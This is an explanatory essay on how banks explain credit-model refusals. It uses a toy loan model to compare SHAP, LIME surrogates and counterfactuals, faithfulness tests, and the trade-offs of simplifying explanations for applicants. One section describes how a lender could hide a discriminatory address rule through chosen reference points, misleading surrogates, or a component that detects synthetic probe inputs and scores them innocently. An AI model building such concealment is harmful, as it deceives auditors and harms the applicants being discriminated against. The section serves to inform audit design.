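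Rudin (2025) explains why this happens in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Lending data are noisy, meaning that two people with identical files may behave differently. One may repay while the other loses a job and doesn't. Noise makes a complex model likely to learn accidents of the past data and do worse on new applicants, so the analyst has to use simpler models. Many of these are about equally good, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film that gives four accounts of the same murder. If there are enough good models, some are probably simple. The argument doesn't extend to problems without noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, and Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate the analysis of images and language.

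### What the bank would lose in accuracy

Rudin's opponents reply that some tasks need a complex model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that readable models cannot adequately handle many real problems. *Stop comparing spells*, which favours readable models, illustrates the difficulty well with an imaginary example. One model uses five bodily measurements and catches 75% of imminent cardiac arrests, while another catches 85% but uses hundreds of variables in combinations that nobody can fully interpret. The article argues that such gaps often exist because people have not tried hard enough to build a good readable model. That may be true, but it doesn't help a hospital that has tried hard and still has the gap.

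For lending, the answer depends on which readable model the bank would use. Lenders have traditionally relied on logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods on credit data, where ensembles (combinations of many models) consistently gained three to five points of AUC. AUC, expressed here as a percentage, is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

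A newer kind of readable model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), seems to close most of that gap. It adds up a separate curve for each input:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a starting value and each f is a curve that the bank's staff can plot to see, for example, how much each level of income adds to the score. The software learns the curves by cycling through the inputs, at each step fitting a small correction to the remaining error. It can also add terms for pairs of inputs, similar to the DL term in our loan model. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests from 2023 in which EBMs did about as well as XGBoost, a popular black-box method that combines many decision trees.

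Newer models have since outperformed EBMs. TabArena is a public leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues chose its 51 datasets by hand from 1,053 (*TabArena*, 2025). They rate models with the Elo system from chess, under which a lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of datasets. In an October 2026 snapshot published in *TabAbax* (2026), a report on one of the competing models, the best EBM has 1,254 points and an average rank of 55 among 99 entries. The leader, Kumo-Tabular, has 1,957 points, which implies that it would beat the EBM on about 98% of datasets.

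Elo points show how often a model wins but not by how much. TabArena measures the margin with improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the model's, averaged over datasets. Improvability is 20.6% for the EBM, 17.8% for a carefully tuned XGBoost and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular. For example, if an EBM had an AUC of 80, which is 20 points short of perfect, a method with a fifth less error would reach 84.

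So an EBM performs only slightly worse than XGBoost, but noticeably worse than the best models of 2026. Several of these are *tabular foundation models*, which learn from many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new one without further tuning. In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks had made no dent in noisy problems "because they can't", which now looks too strong. But the leaderboard averages results over many subjects, so a lender can't use it to work out how much a foundation model would improve predictions on loan applications. TabArena also tests models on a random sample from the same dataset as their training data, which is easier than real lending, where next year's borrowers may face a recession.

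Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) give another reason for a bank to run its own tests. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, they compared 16 readable methods, but no black boxes, on 216 datasets. EBMs did slightly better on yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone will default, but the results overlapped heavily, and no feature of a dataset reliably predicted which method would do best on it. The methods that do the most to keep a model small also took much longer to train.

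Rudin proposed that any organisation that introduces a black-box model should have to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. This seems a sensible rule for a bank even if nobody enforces it. If the black box is better by only half a point of AUC, there seems little reason for applicants to put up with it. The choice is harder if it is better by four points, because the bank would then turn away fewer people who would have repaid.

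*No silver bullet* argues that even when a model is interpretable, people who read reasons straight off it often include facts that made no difference. For example, a decision tree might first split applicants by age and then apply the same tests of default and income on both branches. Anyone who traced our applicant's path would list age among the reasons for refusal, although age could not have changed the result. The article recommends computing the smallest set of facts that was enough to produce the decision. For our applicant, this set contains both the default and the low income, because neither leads to refusal alone.

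### Explaining the same refusal with different methods

If the bank keeps its complex model, we can put ourselves in its engineers' position by pretending that the loan formula is hidden and that we can only enter an application and see the resulting score.

They might begin with a *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The most famous method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the team and divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score.

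The engineers first choose a reference applicant, say one with no recent default and an ordinary income, whose risk is 0.10. The difference to account for is then 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75. They turn the reference applicant into the real one by changing one input at a time, in every possible order:

- If they add the default first, the risk goes from 0.10 to 0.40 and then, with the low income, to 0.85. The default adds 0.30 and the low income 0.45.
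- If they add the low income first, the risk goes from 0.10 to 0.30 and then to 0.85. The low income adds 0.20 and the default 0.55.

Each input's Shapley value is its average over the two orders. This is (0.30 + 0.55) ÷ 2 = 0.425 for the default and (0.45 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.325 for the low income, and the two add up to 0.75, as they should. Each input gets its own term in the formula plus half of the 0.25 that they produce together. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each input a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have a certain set of desirable properties. Computing them exactly for FICO's data, which have 23 inputs, would mean trying more than eight million combinations, so software normally relies on estimates or shortcuts.

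A higher income would have lowered the applicant's risk from 0.85 to 0.40, and the bank would have approved the loan. But it is easy to mistake 0.325 for the amount by which a higher income would have lowered the risk. Someone who does so will calculate 0.85 − 0.325 = 0.525, which is still above the limit, and wrongly tell the applicant that a higher income would not have been enough.

Another option is to imitate the model with a simple formula, known as a *surrogate*. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed the best-known version, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* The software makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them all through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results, usually giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. Our model has only four cases, so we can use them all. If we weight them equally, the best-fitting formula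 without a DL term is:

Risk ≈ 0.0375 + 0.425D + 0.325L

The surrogate looks like an excellent imitation of the model. It accounts for about 95% of the variation in the model's scores (an R-squared of 0.95) and gives the same decision as the model in all four cases. Its two weights equal the Shapley values, but only because there are just two yes-or-no inputs and we gave every case equal weight. With more inputs, the surrogate would usually need a special weighting of the cases to match them.

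But the surrogate's formula is wrong by 0.0625 in every case. It also leaves out the extra risk from having both problems, which took the applicant over the limit. If the bank lowered its limit to 0.45, the surrogate would wrongly refuse people with a default and an ordinary income, because it estimates their risk at 0.4625 instead of 0.40.

The formula depends a good deal on how we weight the cases, and there is no correct answer to how similar a case must be to count. Suppose we decide that someone with neither problem is too unlike our applicant to be relevant, and fit the formula to the other three cases only. We get −0.15 + 0.55D + 0.45L, which matches those three exactly but gives a person with neither problem a risk of minus 15%. This formula better describes what would happen to our applicant if one thing changed, but it describes the model as a whole much less accurately.

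The third approach is a *counterfactual explanation*, which identifies a change to the input that would have produced a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argued for it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as a way to help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. Our applicant's refusal has two such explanations. The risk would have been 0.30 without the recent default and 0.40 without the low income, so either change alone would have reversed the refusal.

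The engineers can find counterfactuals without knowing anything about the formula, and these are exactly true of the model. The engineers still have to decide which ones to pass on. An applicant might be able to earn more but can't undo a default, although it will eventually stop counting as recent. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from one person to the next, and that it gives no guidance on how to combine the model's score with facts from outside the file. A counterfactual also leaves out any factor it doesn't change, so if the bank mentions only the default, the applicant won't learn that income mattered.

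| Method | Question | Answer for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (SHAP) | How much of the difference from a reference score belongs to each input? | Default 0.425, low income 0.325 |
| Surrogate (LIME) | What simple formula behaves like the model in these cases? | 0.0375 + 0.425D + 0.325L |
| Counterfactual | What change would have reversed the decision? | No recent default, or an income that is not low |
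| Smallest sufficient set | Which facts were enough to produce the refusal? | Default and low income together |

These methods all describe the model rather than the world. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) distinguishes how much a fact about an applicant contributes to the score from how well it indicates the risk of default. A model could give a lot of weight to a fact that is nearly worthless as evidence, and a perfect explanation would show the weight without showing that it was a mistake.

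### Checking an explanation against the model

The *faithfulness* of an explanation is how closely it matches what drove the output. Some writers call this correctness or fidelity. It differs from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. "Recent default and low income" is a plausible reason for refusing a loan, so a loan officer would probably accept it even if the model had used other factors.

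With our loan model we can check faithfulness by looking at the formula. When nobody can read the model, the bank needs an indirect test, and Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two families of them in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*

In a removal test, engineers remove inputs one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks as most important, and measure how much the output changes. If the ranking is right, the earlier removals should change the output more than the later ones. In our example, removing the default lowers the risk score by 0.55 and removing the low income lowers it by 0.45, so the Shapley values rank the two correctly.

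Their sizes are harder to judge. The Shapley values of 0.425 and 0.325 look too small compared with the effects of removal. But engineers can also run the test in reverse, starting from the reference applicant and adding each input on its own. The default then raises the risk by only 0.30 and the low income by 0.20, so the same Shapley values look too big. Both tests are reasonable. They disagree because the extra 0.25 applies only when an applicant has both problems, so the removal test includes it in the effect of each input and the reverse test leaves it out.

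Removal tests are also sensitive to how an input is removed, as Baer and colleagues note. We set D to 0, and the bank would then have approved the loan. If we had instead replaced D with a value drawn at random, half of the altered applicants would still have had a default. The average risk across all the altered applicants is 0.575, so the refusal seems to stand. In a photograph, greying out a few patches may produce an image unlike anything the model has met before, and its output may then depend more on the grey patches than on the loss of what they covered. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the model without the removed inputs, but then they are testing a different model.

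The other type of test compares the explanation with a known right answer. Real data rarely come with one, so researchers usually create artificial data in which they have decided what matters. For example, in *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration used 150 synthetic breast X-rays, half of which contained a single lesion in a known position. They applied two explanation methods to a model trained to find lesions. Both methods produce heatmaps, which are coloured overlays showing the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output. The researchers could then measure how much each heatmap overlapped with the lesion.

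But a model doesn't have to use the features its designers intended. It might recognise lesions from a side effect of the way the software drew them. A faithful heatmap would then light up the wrong place and fail the test, while an unfaithful one that lit up the lesion would pass. Baer and colleagues count this overlap as a measure of correctness, but warn that even a very accurate model may not rely on the intended features. Lago and colleagues use nearly the same measurement and call it plausibility. Their label seems better when the model has learned from data, since the position of the lesion shows what a model *should* use. When researchers have written the decision rule themselves, as we did with the loan model, the right answer is known and the overlap does measure faithfulness.

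The bank can also check whether an explanation predicts what the model does in similar cases. This check suits surrogates best, because engineers can run them alongside the model. It takes little work and catches gross errors. But as Rudin pointed out with COMPAS, matching outputs do not prove that the surrogate and the model reach them for the same reasons. A surrogate can also agree with every decision today and disagree tomorrow even though the model hasn't changed, as the example of the lower limit showed.

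It is therefore not surprising when an explanation does well on one check and badly on another. Removal tests depend on how the model treats altered and perhaps unrealistic inputs, comparisons with a right answer depend on the model having learned what somebody intended, and agreement depends on which cases count as similar. A bank that reports a single faithfulness score without naming the test has told its customers very little. (Whether people understand a system better when its explanations are more faithful is a separate question, which needs experiments with people.)

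### Why sound methods disagree

Faithfulness checks would be less important if all the methods gave the same answer. They don't, even when nobody has made a mistake. Here are five answers to the question of how much the default added to our applicant's risk, all correct:

- 0.30, if we read it off the formula as the effect of a default alone.
- 0.425, as a Shapley value against someone with neither problem.
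- 0.55, if we ask how far the risk would fall without it.
- About 0.24, as a Shapley value against the average of all four cases, which is 0.4125.
- Zero, as a Shapley value against someone who also has a recent default but has an ordinary income.

The first three methods differ only because of the DL term. Without it, all three would give 0.30. Complex models are useful largely because they pick up such combinations, so the methods are likely to differ most on the models they are needed for.

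The other differences come from the choice of reference, which can change which reason comes first. If the applicant is compared with someone who has a default but an ordinary income, the whole excess risk of 0.45 comes from low income. If the comparison is with someone who has a low income but no default, the whole excess of 0.55 comes from the default. Both comparisons are defensible. In practice people often use the average applicant. Tajouri and colleagues do this in an invented credit example that starts from an average score of 0.4, adds 0.3 for recent defaults and 0.2 for low income, and subtracts 0.1 for a stable job. The choice of reference can also change the main reason in more realistic credit models. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* describes an applicant who had recently missed a payment by a serious margin and was using 53% of their available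 card credit. The missed payment was the main reason for the low score when the applicant was compared with a broad group of people who had nearly passed, but the main reason changed with the group.

The heatmap methods on the breast X-rays disagreed for a different reason. One, Ablation CAM, switches off parts of the model in turn to measure what each contributes, and its heatmaps overlapped fairly well with the lesions. The other, Eigen CAM, picks out the dominant patterns of activity inside the model and often highlighted other areas. Lago and colleagues say this is because a dominant pattern may have little to do with a small lesion. They also found that the heatmaps changed noticeably when they reduced the simulated radiation dose or rotated the image, even though the model's accuracy stayed much the same.

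When methods conflict, it is usually better to choose the one that fits what the applicant asked. Averaging them or going with the majority makes little sense if they are suited to different questions. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual, even if the Shapley values differ from it. One who asks why they did worse than other people needs an attribution and a clear statement of who those people are.

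Even if everyone used the same method, explanations could still disagree, because similarly accurate models can rely on different inputs. Rudin and colleagues took four of the models that predicted default about equally well on the FICO data and measured how much each model's error rose when they scrambled one input at a time. Scrambling an outside credit-risk estimate increased the error of boosted trees by 18% but hardly affected a logistic regression. The logistic regression depended most on how much of their available credit people were using. Scrambling that input increased its error by 23% but did not affect the two-layer model. So a faithful explanation of a refusal may depend on which of several equally good models the bank chose, and the applicant could reasonably wonder whether another would have approved the loan.

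### How a provider could hide a discriminatory rule

So far we have assumed that the bank wants to know the truth. A bank or software company with something to hide could exploit this freedom to choose.

Suppose we replace low income, the second input in our formula, with N, an address in a particular neighbourhood where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. The numbers stay the same, so people with a recent default are refused only if they live in that neighbourhood. An applicant who lives there and has a recent default gets a risk of 0.85 and asks for an explanation.

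The provider could calculate Shapley values against a reference applicant from the same neighbourhood with no default. The default's value would then be 0.55 and the neighbourhood's would be zero. The provider would not be lying, and an auditor who repeated the calculation would get the same numbers. Or the provider could offer the counterfactual that the bank would have approved the loan without the default. This is also true, but it would leave out another true counterfactual, that the same person with the same default would have got the loan at a different address.

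A surrogate could hide the rule even from someone who checks it carefully. Imagine 100 applicants, divided like this:

| | Other addresses | The neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| No recent default | 60 approved | 25 approved |
| Recent default | 5 approved | 10 refused |

The provider announces that the model refuses people who have recently defaulted. This simple rule matches the decision for 95 of the 100 applicants, including everyone the bank refused. It also passes an obvious test, because removing the default from any of the ten refused applicants would reverse the decision. The rule fails only for the five defaulters from other addresses, whose loans the bank approved. These five cases are the evidence of discrimination, but they look like a small error in a report that gives 95% agreement. The five applicants also have no reason to complain or ask for an explanation.

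More elaborate deception is possible because LIME and most versions of SHAP work by running invented applications through the model. Some of these look odd, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A provider could add a component that recognises such cases and scores them by an innocent rule, while still scoring real applicants by the discriminatory one. The explanation would then describe the innocent rule, because it is based on the invented applications.

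Using a readable model makes most of these tricks harder, since anyone who sees the formula will see N in it, but concealment is still possible. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) examines models of the same additive family as EBMs and warns about those that use as few inputs as possible. Such a model may show no effect of race because the racial bias has shifted into a related input such as postcode, where people are less likely to notice it. This can happen by accident, but since many models are often about equally accurate, a provider could also deliberately search for the one whose inputs look most acceptable.

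Because of these possibilities, the auditor, not the provider, should choose the reference applicants, preferably before seeing any results. The provider should disclose every change that would reverse a decision on its own, not just one. Removal tests should cover the inputs that an explanation leaves out as well as those it includes. For example, moving our applicant to another address lowers the risk from 0.85 to 0.40, which exposes the rule. It is most useful for the auditor to be able to run the live system on pairs of realistic applications that differ only in the suspect input. A refused applicant can do none of this alone, and with only a letter they cannot tell an honest explanation from one chosen because it hides the rule.

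## Simplifying the account without making it false

Once the bank knows what drove the score, it has to write to the applicant. A full account of a real credit model would be far too long for anyone without training to understand. A three-sentence letter is readable but may not describe the model accurately. Researchers faced this problem decades ago, when they tried to build programs that could explain medical advice to doctors.

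### Traces and reconstructions in early expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that advised doctors on treating infections, was one of the first to offer explanations. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), MYCIN's users could ask "why" to get the facts relevant to their query, and "how" to get the steps behind a conclusion. The answers came from the program's *trace*, the record of its reasoning.

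A trace is about as faithful as an explanation can be, but *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) showed that faithfulness was not enough. Swartout worked with a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that becomes poisonous at doses not far above the useful one. The program reduced the dose for patients with conditions that made them more sensitive to the drug. When a doctor asked how it had dealt with a patient's thyroid disease, it printed an English version of its code. It had added the disease to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and added the disease to a third list. All of this was true, but three of the four steps were bookkeeping that the program needed to report later why it had reduced the dose. The doctor had to work out from the 0.67 that the program was reducing the dose.

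These users were medical staff, who knew far more about drugs than most loan applicants know about lending. They lacked expertise only in the software, but a faithful account of it was still more likely to confuse them than to help.

The easy alternative was for programmers to write the explanations in advance. Swartout pointed out that programmers can then change the code without changing the text, so the explanations may no longer match what the program does. A bank that keeps a standard list of reasons for refusing applications runs the same risk each time it retrains its model.

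Swartout instead had one program write another. The first used a store of medical facts and principles to build the new digitalis program, and recorded how it did so. The new program could then explain that it reduces the dose when potassium is low because low potassium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. If the doctor then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter answer and pointed out the similarity. Much of this explanation is justification, but it is also true of the program, because the principle had shaped the code.

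Wick and Thompson (1992) argued in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* that traces of a system's reasoning suit the engineers who maintain the system much better than its users. A good explanation, they argued, often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information from elsewhere. Their method leaves the expert system unchanged and uses a separate process to build an explanation that leads from the data to the conclusion. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, compares this to what human experts do. They remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from textbooks and other knowledge, which may be one reason they explain things well. If a system's strategy is too complicated for some user, Wick adds, "a second more understandable approach could be substituted" when explaining the solution to that person.

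Moore and Paris (1991) argued in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* that people can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. Software should therefore, in their view, generate the explanation from the same knowledge it used to solve the problem.

Whether to give users the program's own reasoning or a simpler reconstruction seems to depend on what they want to do. A doctor deciding whether to give a certain dose can use any good argument for it, including a simpler one from a textbook that the program didn't use. But this makes a reconstruction closer to a justification than an explanation. An applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would have helped needs the model's own reasoning, because other reasoning might give the same result for this application and a different one for the next. Wick reports that researchers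 at a 1993 workshop found the system's actual method most useful for such "What if?" and "Why not?" questions, although they thought reconstructions could also answer them for some users.

### The same tension in Leslie's guide

Leslie asks for explanations that are something like both a trace and a reconstruction. They should be "sparse but complete and sound", and should also explain the rationale in everyday terms, as if a reasoning person had produced the result.

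Leslie argues for explaining a model's output in everyday terms because people put their own purposes and values into the model when they decide what it should predict and which facts it should count. Whoever explains the output has to translate it back into those purposes and values. This works well for choices that somebody made. If the bank's staff included income because they wanted to know whether applicants could afford the repayments, the writer of the letter can tell the applicant so. But if the model relies on a pattern that nobody chose, there is no human reasoning to translate, and the writer will be tempted to make some up.

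It is also hard to make an explanation both sparse and complete. Leslie recommends that an explanation include error ranges, performance measures, confirmation that the system meets its fairness criteria, and access to records of the design process. A loan officer might want all of this, but few loan applicants would read it.

The guide acknowledges that post hoc explanations can mislead, and it tells teams to ask how a tool might confuse people before they adopt it. Tajouri and colleagues distinguish expert explanations, which serve to check and improve a model, from "popularized" ones for lay people, which aim to justify decisions or build trust. That purpose is more worrying, because a false explanation can serve it too.

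### Soundness and completeness

An explanation's *soundness* is how much of its content is true of the system, and its *completeness* is how much of the system it covers. They correspond to "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth" in a witness's oath. "Your recent default raised your risk score" is sound but far from complete. The simple surrogate formula we fitted to the loan model is more complete but less sound, because it covers every applicant but gets every score slightly wrong.

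Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) use "completeness" differently in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*. They define it as how accurately an explanation describes a model's behaviour, which is closer to what this section calls soundness.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too much, too little, or just right?*, investigated whether soundness or completeness matters more to non-experts. Seventeen people used a music recommender that explained its choices. Some received explanations that were high in both qualities, some received explanations that were middling in both, and the rest received explanations that were high in one and low in the other. The researchers then assessed each person's *mental model*, their picture of how the recommender worked.

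Completeness mattered more than soundness. Adding certain kinds of information improved people's mental models and made the explanations seem more worth the effort of reading, which surprised the researchers because there was more to read. When explanations were so oversimplified that soundness was very low, people found them more mentally demanding and lost trust in them, which made them less likely to pay attention to explanations at all.

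With only four or five people in each group, these results are suggestive at best. The setting also matters, because someone who uses a music recommender sees many songs and can notice when an explanation doesn't fit. A refused applicant gets one letter about one decision and has nothing to compare it with, so an unsound explanation may go unnoticed and do more harm. A bank would be wrong to conclude from this study that its explanations can be a little less truthful as long as they are thorough.

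The same researchers later proposed four principles for explaining AI systems to non-experts: be sound, be complete, don't overwhelm people, and be iterative. Being complete conflicts with not overwhelming people, but explaining iteratively, a little at a time over several exchanges, is a way to get some of both.

### Leaving out, rounding, translating and inventing

"Simplifying" can mean at least four different things, and some are much riskier than others.

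A simplified explanation can mislead readers even if the writer only leaves things out and every remaining sentence is true. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) warn that people infer incorrect information that the explanation never conveyed. They suggest pairing explanations so that one makes up for the gaps in the other.

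Leaving out an exception is especially risky because people will apply the general rule where it doesn't hold. In an example from *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026), each extra thousand square feet adds $63,000 to the price of a small house but $240,000 to that of a house already over 2,500 square feet. Someone who knew only the rule for small houses would think that 200 more square feet added $12,600 to the price of a large house, instead of $48,000. Wang and colleagues favour teaching people one rule first and then how it changes in other cases. This would suit the loan model, where a low income adds 20 points out of 100 to the risk, or 45 if the applicant also has a recent default.

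Rounding makes a statement slightly false, but the writer knows by how much, and it is harmless unless it hides a difference that matters. If the bank rounded risk scores to the nearest tenth, applicants with risks of 0.46 and 0.54 would both receive a score of 0.5, although the bank approves the first and refuses the second. Leslie describes a similar problem with risk bands from 1 to 10. Two people in band 9 may differ more in risk than two people in bands 1 and 4, so Leslie wants the explanation to give the underlying probabilities as well. Most applicants would probably find it more useful to know how far they were from the limit.

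Replacing a technical term with an everyday word misleads readers when the word covers more or less than the model's input does. In Swartout's informal trials in 1979, the digitalis program asked whether a patient's kidney function was stable. One user could not tell whether "stable" included kidneys that were working badly but not getting worse, which it did. For the bank, the word most likely to cause trouble is "income". If the model counts only salary, an applicant who also lives on benefits or child maintenance will misunderstand a letter about their low income and may think the bank has the wrong figure, so "salary" would be a better word.

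Even a good translation into familiar terms can change how an explanation works. Wang and colleagues suggest that lay patients may prefer to hear about height and weight instead of body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Height and weight contain all the information needed to calculate BMI, but in an explanation that uses them, the effect of weight depends on height. Losing 10 kilograms lowers BMI by 3.9 for someone 1.60 metres tall and by 2.8 for someone 1.90 metres tall.

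People often interpret explanations of image models for themselves. Buijsman (2023) observes in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that if a heatmap highlights a shovel, people tend to assume that the model recognised a shovel. The model may only have responded to a colour, a shape or some more complicated combination.

Inventing a reason differs from all of these because the writer doesn't start from what the model did. Even a sound justification is an invention if the writer passes it off as the model's reason. Wick's substitute approach is also invention unless the user knows the explanation is a substitute. Invented reasons are hard to spot because writers choose them to be plausible, whereas a true reason may sound odd.

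### Three letters about one refusal

Here are three letters the bank might send to our applicant, who has a recent default and a low income.

*Letter A.* "Your risk score was 85 out of 100, and we refuse applications that score above 50. Compared with an applicant who has neither problem, your recent default added 42.5 points and your low income added 32.5."

*Letter B.* "We refused your application because you recently defaulted on a debt."

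*Letter C.* "We refused your application because you have both a recent default and a low income. If either had been different, and everything else had stayed the same, we would have approved it."

None of the letters contains a false statement. Letter A uses the Shapley values, and its numbers are correct. Letter B is incomplete but true, because the bank would have approved the loan without the default. But an applicant who wants to know what would change the result will draw different conclusions from each letter.

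| | If the income had not been low | If there had been no recent default |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of letter A expects | 85 − 32.5 = 52.5, refusal | 85 − 42.5 = 42.5, approval |
| Reader of letter B expects | Refusal | Approval |
| Reader of letter C expects | Approval | Approval |
| The model gives | 40, approval | 30, approval |

Letter A has the most detail but still misleads, because a reader can easily subtract a Shapley value as if it were the effect of a change. The applicant might then put off applying again for years, although a better-paid job would have been enough.

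The mistake is natural because the subtraction would be right for many scores. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) distinguishes three things a lender can provide: how important each factor was, what difference in the facts would have led to approval, and what the applicant's best course of action is. It describes the classic FICO credit score as a simple linear model, in which readers can work out the effect of a change from the weights. American lenders have historically given people only the importance of each factor and left them to calculate the rest. That calculation fails for our loan model because part of the 32.5 points comes from the combination of a low income and a default.

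The error could easily arise between departments without anyone being careless. Paterakis and colleagues describe how engineers believe that a ranked list of influential variables makes the model's reasoning clear, and give it to people who want to know how a given action would change the prediction. An engineer at the bank would know that Shapley values don't answer that question, but the person writing the letters might not.

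Letter B fails in a different way. It leaves out income, so the reader assumes income made no difference. The reader might then warn a friend with a good salary and a recent default not to apply, although the bank would approve the friend.

Letter C is shorter than letter A and gets both changes right, but it leaves out the score, so the applicant can't tell how far over the limit they were. It will also go out of date if the bank changes its rules. If the bank lowered the limit from 50 to 35, a higher income would no longer be enough, because the score would still be 40. The letter is not advice either, because the applicant may only be able to earn more by changing jobs, and a real model might count a new job against them. This is why letter C needs the words "and everything else had stayed the same", although it would be kinder to explain them.

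### Whether a false explanation can still give understanding

Our loan model needs little simplification because its whole formula fits in a sentence or two. With a real model, the bank may not be able to write a short explanation that is strictly true of the whole model. Some philosophers think this matters less than it seems to, because science contains many useful falsehoods.

The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. Both assumptions are false, but the law still helps people understand why a sealed can bursts in a fire, because the size of the molecules has almost no effect on whether it bursts. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an *idealisation*.

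Will Fleisher applies this to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Critics object that a post hoc method only rationalises a decision, because it uses a surrogate, a separate and simpler system that works quite differently from the model. Fleisher replies that scientific models also work differently from the things they represent, yet people gain real understanding from them. If we think of a surrogate as an idealised model of the black box, being partly false no longer counts against it in principle. Andrés Páez had made a related argument in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that explanations should aim at understanding and that this lets us relax the requirement that they be strictly true, which many machine-learning models make impossible to meet.

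Emily Sullivan accepts the comparison with science but notes that scientists have to show that an idealisation works for a given purpose. In *SIDEs* (2024), Sullivan argues that researchers should evaluate AI explanations in the same way, to separate successful idealisations from deceptive ones. Sullivan found that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods were liable to fail as idealisations, and suggested remedies.

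Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, reject the whole approach. They call explainable AI "fool's gold" and describe the algorithms that produce post hoc explanations as "insincere-by-design". They argue that users cannot tell from such an explanation what is happening inside the black box, and cannot rely on it to decide what to do. They would prefer organisations to choose openly between an interpretable model and a possibly more accurate opaque one. An earlier paper by Babic and others, which the trade publication Health Exec summarised in *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, called the result of such explanations "ersatz understanding".

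Our surrogate formula shows that both sides are partly right. It is false because it ignores the extra risk from having both problems, but it works as an idealisation of who gets a loan, since it gives the right decision in all four cases. It also gives the right answer about a higher income, which would lower our applicant's score from 0.7875 to 0.4625, under the limit.

The reader of letter A mistakenly mixed the idealisation with reality. They took the true score of 0.85 and subtracted a weight that fits only with the surrogate's score of 0.7875. The 0.0625 difference between the two scores was just enough to turn an approval into a refusal. An engineer would know not to combine the surrogate's weight with the true score, as a physicist knows not to use the ideal gas law for a gas about to turn into a liquid. The applicant would not know this, and letter A contains no warning.

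The defenders seem to be right that a false explanation can be good enough for a particular purpose, and Babic and Cohen are right that the person reading it usually can't tell whether it is good enough. But this doesn't show that only interpretable models are acceptable. The reader of letter C can't verify it either, although it is exactly true. An applicant also can't verify a letter about a perfectly readable model unless the bank publishes the model and the applicant, or somebody helping them, can work through it. In every case the applicant depends on someone else having checked. The bank can check because it can run the model.

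Buijsman discusses an argument by Durán and Jongsma that a person who looks at a heatmap or decision tree has only a "very appealing visual output", and would need a further explanation to be sure that it represents the model. The worry is that this checking would never end. Buijsman replies that this depends on the method. It is hard to judge how well a linear approximation matches the model's reasons, but a counterfactual correctly identifies a change that leads to a different output, and people can confirm this by making the change and looking at the result, without another explanation method. This gives the bank a good reason to prefer letters like C, which contain claims it can test one at a time.

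### Writing a short version that holds up

An idealised explanation needs a stated purpose. For an applicant the bank has refused, the purpose is usually to understand what counted in the decision and what would have changed it, and the bank can write its explanation to serve that purpose.

The bank's letter should start by stating what kind of information it leaves out and whether that information mattered. For example, "We also looked at your address and employment history. Neither would have changed our decision on its own" saves the applicant a good deal of guessing. Someone has to run the model to check this, and the words "on its own" have to stay unless someone has also tested the factors together. If the letter gives a general rule, it should include any exception that affects the applicant. Adding that "other factors may apply" is useless, because that would be true of every letter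 the bank sends.

Before sending a new type of letter, the bank should check whether it leads readers to predict the model's decisions correctly. Staff would list the changes that applicants are most likely to consider, such as earning more, waiting until the default is no longer recent, or asking for a smaller loan. Someone who has not seen the model would then read the letter and predict the result of each change, and an engineer would run the same changes through the model. Letter A fails this test. The bank should take errors in both directions seriously, because an applicant who wrongly expects a refusal may never apply again, and one who wrongly expects an approval may spend two years working towards a change that makes no difference.

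A bank can't do this by hand for every applicant. It could test each standard wording on a sample of real cases, including some close to the limit, and have software run the most likely changes for each applicant before sending the letter. If letter C went automatically to everyone with both problems, the software check would catch the applicants for whom a third factor was also enough to cause a refusal.

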